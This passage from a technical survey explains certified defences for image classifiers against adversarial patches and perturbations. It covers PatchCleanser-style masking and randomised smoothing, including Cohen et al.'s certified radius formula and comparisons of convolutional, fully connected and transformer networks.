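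In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) kept the columns fixed and changed only the network. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, certified accuracy was 18.3% for ResNet-50 and 31.6% for a vision transformer of similar size. For a larger pair, it was 28.1% and 38.3%. They expected transformers to do better because a transformer can combine information from all visible parts of the image in every layer, while a convolutional network widens its windows gradually and has to process the hidden pixels too. Local filters may therefore be a disadvantage when a certificate depends on recognising partly hidden images.

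### Patch certificates in 2025 and 2026

PatchCleanser was still the state of the art for images with a single label according to *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends it to images with several labels. Newer defences such as *CertMask* (2025) and *MRCert* (2026) also use masks. *MRCert* addresses images that already contain a patch when the network receives them, whereas PatchCleanser's certificates are for clean, labelled test images. Locality can still save computation, because it lets *PatchCURE* (2023) apply the masks to an intermediate feature map instead of rerunning the earlier layers for every mask.

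Masks work badly when a small detail determines the class. On traffic signs, a mask large enough to cover a patch can also hide the digits of a speed limit. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7 to 4.8% of the signs. Training the networks on images covered by pairs of the defence's masks raised this to between 53.5 and 60.0%. Both networks were convolutional, and the gain of about 50 percentage points came from training, with no change of architecture.

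### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one by adding Gaussian noise to the image many times and returning the most frequent answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel, $p_A$ the probability of the most frequent answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the new classifier's answer can't change within the $\ell_2$ radius

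$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable is below with probability $p$. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32.

The proof for two classes considers every function that returns class A with probability $p_A$ around the image, and asks which one loses A most easily when a perturbation $\delta$ moves the centre of the noise. The worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$. For this classifier, the probability of A falls to

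$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The actual network can't do worse than this, whatever its layers look like. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius is possible if one knows only the two probabilities. A network with a small Lipschitz constant therefore gets no larger certificate unless it also classifies noisy images more reliably.

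Architecture can still matter, as in the white-dot and black-dot task of Singla and colleagues. With 784 pixels, a wide fully connected network classifies by the value of the dot's pixel, and a wide shift-invariant network classifies by total brightness. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ changes the dot's pixel by about 0.25, so the fully connected network classifies 99.997% of the noisy copies correctly, and its certified radius is 1. The same noise changes the total brightness by about $0.25 \times \sqrt{784} = 7$, so the shift-invariant network classifies only 55.7% correctly, and its radius is 0.036. Both radii equal the networks' distances to the decision boundary without smoothing, because smoothing doesn't change a linear classifier and the formula gives its exact distance.

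In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated from a limited number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If 1,000 copies all give the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993. With $\sigma = 0.25$, this limits the certified radius to 0.62, even for the fully connected network in the example.

Cohen and colleagues smoothed a residual convolutional network with random noise and certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. LipNeXt's deterministic certificates from 2026 cover 41.2% at a radius of only 0.14, but they need no repeated sampling. In smoothing, more noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. At a radius of 3, the best noise level gave a certified accuracy of 12% and a clean accuracy of 44%. Guarantees from smoothing apply only to the smoothed classifier, so the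 original network may still be easy to fool.

A search found no study that applies smoothing to both a plain fully connected network and a convolutional one on the same data. The closest comparison is in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), which used a version of smoothing that removes much of the noise before classification. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, a small vision transformer had higher certified accuracy than ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but the difference was smaller for a more modern convolutional network. On photographs, a convolutional network would probably get larger certificates than a plain fully connected one because it classifies them more accurately, provided it remains more accurate under noise.
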